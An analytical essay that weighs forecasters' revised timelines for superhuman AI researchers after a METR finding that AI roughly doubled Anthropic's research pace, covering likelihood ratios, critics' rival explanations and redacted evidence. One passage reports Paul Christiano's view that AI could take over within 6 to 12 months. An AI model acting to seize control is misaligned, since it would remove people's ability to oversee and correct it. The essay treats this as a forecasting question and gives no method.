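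This filter treats METR's estimate as exact. If the true factor is 1.4, the runs that match 1.7 are the wrong ones to keep, and they will tend to have the most extreme assumptions. The group also didn't know why its model had failed to predict the acceleration, so the surviving runs may share whatever fault caused the failure. It published quickly and invited corrections, though it thought errors were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. The post, as edited on 11 November, still gives these dates.

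All the authors now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development. Lifland's median had been about 2030, and Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of arrival before 2029. They give Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

### How strong the evidence had to be

Dividing a forecaster's new odds by the old ones gives the likelihood ratio implied by the revision. The August forecasts for the Automated Coder (AC) set an upper limit on the old odds of a SAR, because a SAR should not arrive before an AC. Linear interpolation between the published dates gives each forecaster's chance of an AC before 2028. The table starts from an assumed, lower chance of a SAR and shows the likelihood ratio needed to raise it to 50% or 65%.

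| Forecaster | AC before 2028 | SAR before 2028 (assumed) | Ratio to reach 50% | Ratio to reach 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 53% | 30% | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Halstead | 30% | 20% | 4.0 | 7.4 |
| Lifland | 19% | 12% | 7.3 | 13.6 |

Lifland needed the strongest evidence because he had given early arrival the lowest chance. Even if he had put the chance of a SAR as high as 19%, he would have needed a likelihood ratio of 4.3 to reach 50%.

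Whether METR's report could supply such ratios depends partly on how improbable its finding was. Lifland and colleagues wrote that even their most aggressive distribution, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be multiplying the pace by at least 1.7 in November. That figure came from the model with Kokotajlo's inputs, before any adjustment for the model's mistakes, though some readers took it as his own forecast.

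The low figure makes the result more surprising, but it also makes an error by METR more plausible. Suppose METR had a 60% chance of reporting what it did if AI's factor really was 1.7 or more. The table gives the results for different chances that METR would have reported the same thing if the factor was lower. It starts from a 4% chance that the factor was 1.7 or more and a 30% chance of a SAR before 2028, and assumes that a factor of 1.7 raises the chance of a SAR to 95%.

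| Chance of a mistaken finding | Chance that the factor is 1.7 or more | Chance of a SAR before 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 41% |
| 5% | 33% | 50% |
| 2% | 56% | 65% |

METR would not have been surprised if the overall pace had risen by a factor of only 1.3, so a 2% chance of a mistaken finding looks too low. If that chance were 10%, METR's report alone would not have taken Kokotajlo past 50%. But the model's 4% was probably too low to treat as his belief. If he had started at 10%, the report would have taken him to 52% even with a 10% chance of a mistaken finding. The split at 1.7 is crude, because a true factor of 1.5 would also be a reason to expect a SAR sooner.

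METR's report could justify a revision the size of Kokotajlo's if he had already doubted his model, but it is hard to see how it could justify Lifland's by itself. If a SAR is coming before 2028, METR might have had a 60% chance of finding such an acceleration. Lifland's revision requires a likelihood ratio of 7.3, so the chance would have to be only about 8% if a SAR is coming later. By November, 8% was too low, because Anthropic had already published a pace of 1.7 and an acceleration could easily be real without leading to a SAR within 14 months.

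However, the forecasters were revising forecasts from August, so their ratios also had to account for everything they had learned since. They called METR's report the biggest single influence, but the system cards for Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 were already out. Together, the autumn's evidence may have been strong enough to justify Lifland's revision, provided he counted each benchmark score only once, however many times Anthropic or METR reported it.

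### How other forecasters responded

Zvi agreed with the direction of these revisions but thought most of the evidence had been available earlier. He asked why people had needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own pace. He also worried that some people had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline scenario. He put the probability of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and said he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

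His complaint is fair about the pace of progress, which had been public for weeks. But METR is an outside group that had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so its conclusion is better evidence than the same claim from Anthropic, which makes the product. People who had discounted Anthropic's statements because of its interests could reasonably revise their forecasts when METR supported those statements.

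Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, predicted very rapid progress very soon and said AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. That range is for a possible takeover, so it is not comparable with a median for a SAR. He called for a pause until alignment (getting AI to have the aims its developers intend) and security are much better. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed him, also shortened his timeline.

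Ramez Naam does not accept that the benchmark trends point to imminent superintelligence, because AI completes much shorter tasks in real research at OpenAI and Google than its benchmark scores imply. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* he calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100.

Part of this disagreement is about where AI stands today. Naam notes that the 80% time horizon has doubled with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). At Anthropic's new pace of about 29 points a year on its own version of the index, the AECI, the horizon would double about every two months. Even a 100-fold gap is fewer than seven doublings, so AI would close it in about 14 months if its performance on real work improved as fast as its scores.

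Naam denies that real work is improving that fast. His evidence from OpenAI is mixed, since success rates on its longer tasks rose about as quickly as the benchmark trend predicts. But METR's estimate can't be used to refute him either, because it covers only well-specified tasks, and a SAR has to decide what is worth trying when nobody has specified the task. Both sides could be right about their own data. AI may now be writing research code much faster while people still make most of the decisions that limit progress.

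### One company's pace and the field's

METR studied only Anthropic, and a company that is catching up with its rivals can speed up without advancing the frontier, meaning the best performance of any company's models. Naam thinks catching up explains much of the public part of Anthropic's acceleration. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up, though they left open how much came from AI. Their finding is compatible with METR's on training compute, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

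*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, gives the most detailed version of the catching-up argument. The pace of the ECI frontier roughly doubled in 2024, almost entirely because OpenAI's models started improving faster. Anthropic's models did not speed up then, but their pace roughly doubled in late 2025, and the change is visible in ordinary ECI scores even without internal models. Each company has therefore doubled its pace once, at a different time, and the frontier has not become four times as fast.

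OpenAI's speed-up came with reasoning models, trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Nobody credited it to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speed-up a year later should not have the same cause. This explanation is a serious rival to METR's. It also weakens the argument that Rodriguez reports, because on nostalgebraist's reading OpenAI stayed on its faster trend after a one-off change of method, without AI doing much of the research. A lasting speed-up at Anthropic is therefore not enough to show that AI is causing it.

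METR can reply that its account allows for this, since it thinks other causes mattered a great deal in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. That would require AI to become the main cause just as the effect of the earlier ones faded, which is possible but harder to confirm from a chart of scores. METR's better evidence on this point may be in the parts that Anthropic redacted.

The public frontier has been rising by about 15 points a year. If Anthropic now leads the field and keeps gaining 29 points a year, the frontier will soon rise faster, which would settle the dispute. If the frontier keeps rising by 15 instead, either Anthropic was catching up or its own index exaggerates the gain. Forecasts of a SAR depend on when the first company builds one, so they should give more weight to the leader's pace than to the average.

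### How much the unreleased models add

The unreleased models were the only new entries in METR's benchmark data, and they may add less information than the same number of distinct models would. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and noticed that two of the unreleased models had the same dates as public models. dprkay thinks each pair is two versions of one underlying model. The unreleased versions score 1.6 or 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at the new pace.

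The newest internal model, Model 4, is further from anything public. dprkay guesses that it belongs to the larger Mythos family, partly because it scores so well. If so, part of its lead over the smaller Opus models comes from its size. dprkay thinks that a jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace, fits METR's data quite well, but that a jump with no later change of pace does not.

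This alternative fit makes little difference to a simple forecast. If a SAR was five years away at the old pace, it would take 2.6 years at a steady 1.9 times that pace. It would take 2.9 years if progress first jumped ahead by four months' worth at the old pace, then continued at 1.63 times that pace. Someone who thinks a SAR will arrive in 2027 must either believe it was already close at the old pace or expect progress to speed up again.

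### A one-off gain or a lasting feedback

Whether progress speeds up again depends on whether AI's help keeps growing. The AI Futures Project's figures are 1.2 for May and 1.7 for November, so AI's addition to the pace grew 3.5-fold, from 0.2 to 0.7. The table shows how long it would take from November, under different assumptions, to make as much progress as five years at the old pace would have produced, ignoring every other change.

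| AI's addition to the pace | Time needed |
|---|---|
| stays at 0.7 | 2.9 years |
| grows 1.75-fold every six months | 20 months |
| grows 3.5-fold every six months | 13 months |

The middle case is what the forecasters would have projected if the factor in May had been 1.4 instead of 1.2, so a small error in one past estimate shifts the projection by seven months. METR's finding that the pace doubled cannot show which case is right, because it covers one period and does not measure how the pace will change.

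AI's help could stop growing once coding is no longer the bottleneck, or if compute runs short. METR was not confident that it had ruled out such limits for the next year. According to ETV Bharat, METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

Growth also depends on the generation time, which is how long a better AI takes to help build the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) proves that capability can grow towards infinity at a finite date only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Otherwise growth can still be faster than exponential, but capability stays finite at every date.

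Anthropic finished three internal models in about four months, but its generation time may be longer than that pace implies. If dprkay is right that some were versions of models the public also had, they were not separate generations. dprkay also expects a fairly long delay before a new model affects later research, since staff have to learn to use it. Both points count against the fastest projections, though neither rules out a SAR in 2027.

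### Relying on evidence that readers cannot see

McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said that publishing what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Naam called Anthropic irresponsible for withholding the information, since OpenAI had published detailed data about its own research.

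A reader who has seen only METR's conclusion should update less than someone who has seen the evidence for it. METR may have data that would justify a likelihood ratio of 50. But if a reader thinks METR would report an AI-driven acceleration 80% of the time if there was one and 20% if there was not, that reader's ratio is 4, however strong the unseen data is. The ratio for a SAR before 2028 is smaller still, because an acceleration makes early arrival more likely but does not guarantee it.

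METR probably would not report an acceleration lightly. It takes no payment from AI companies for its assessments, although they provide access to their models. Its team had not expected the result, and it has publicly disagreed with Anthropic before. In its review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the argument did not adequately support the report's conclusion that the risk was very low.

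However, Anthropic supplied the data, decided what METR could publish and was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. A reputation for fast progress might attract investors, but the finding also suggested that the company was at or near the point where its own policy requires stronger safeguards, so it is unclear whether the finding served its interests. A more serious concern is that two Anthropic researchers worked closely with METR on the analysis, so METR may have unintentionally adopted some of their assumptions. Anthropic's promised report will help to check this only if it includes data as well as conclusions.

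### What happened to the ranges

The forecasters' medians moved closer together. In August, those for an AC ran from November 2027 to January 2030, a spread of 26 months. In November, all of the forecasters thought a SAR, a harder milestone, would probably arrive within the same calendar year. They had reacted to the same report and used the same model, so their agreement is little evidence that the date is right.

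Each person's own range may have shrunk much less. Suppose Lifland's chance of a SAR before 2028 rose from 12% to 50%, and the evidence did not help him choose among later dates. The probabilities of all later dates would then fall by the same proportion, from a total of 88% to 50%. In August he gave a 10% chance that even an AC would arrive after October 2070, so his chance of a SAR arriving after that date would still be at least 5.7%. His median would have moved about three years, but his 80% interval would still extend into the 2050s or beyond.

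To shorten the late end much further, he would need evidence against obstacles that could delay a SAR for decades, such as a lasting lack of research taste or a limit on compute. METR's search for bottlenecks provides such evidence, but it covered only the next 12 months. The TED-AI forecasts also leave plenty of room for delay, since even the forecaster who gave 65% for arrival before 2028 left a 35% chance that it would come later or never.
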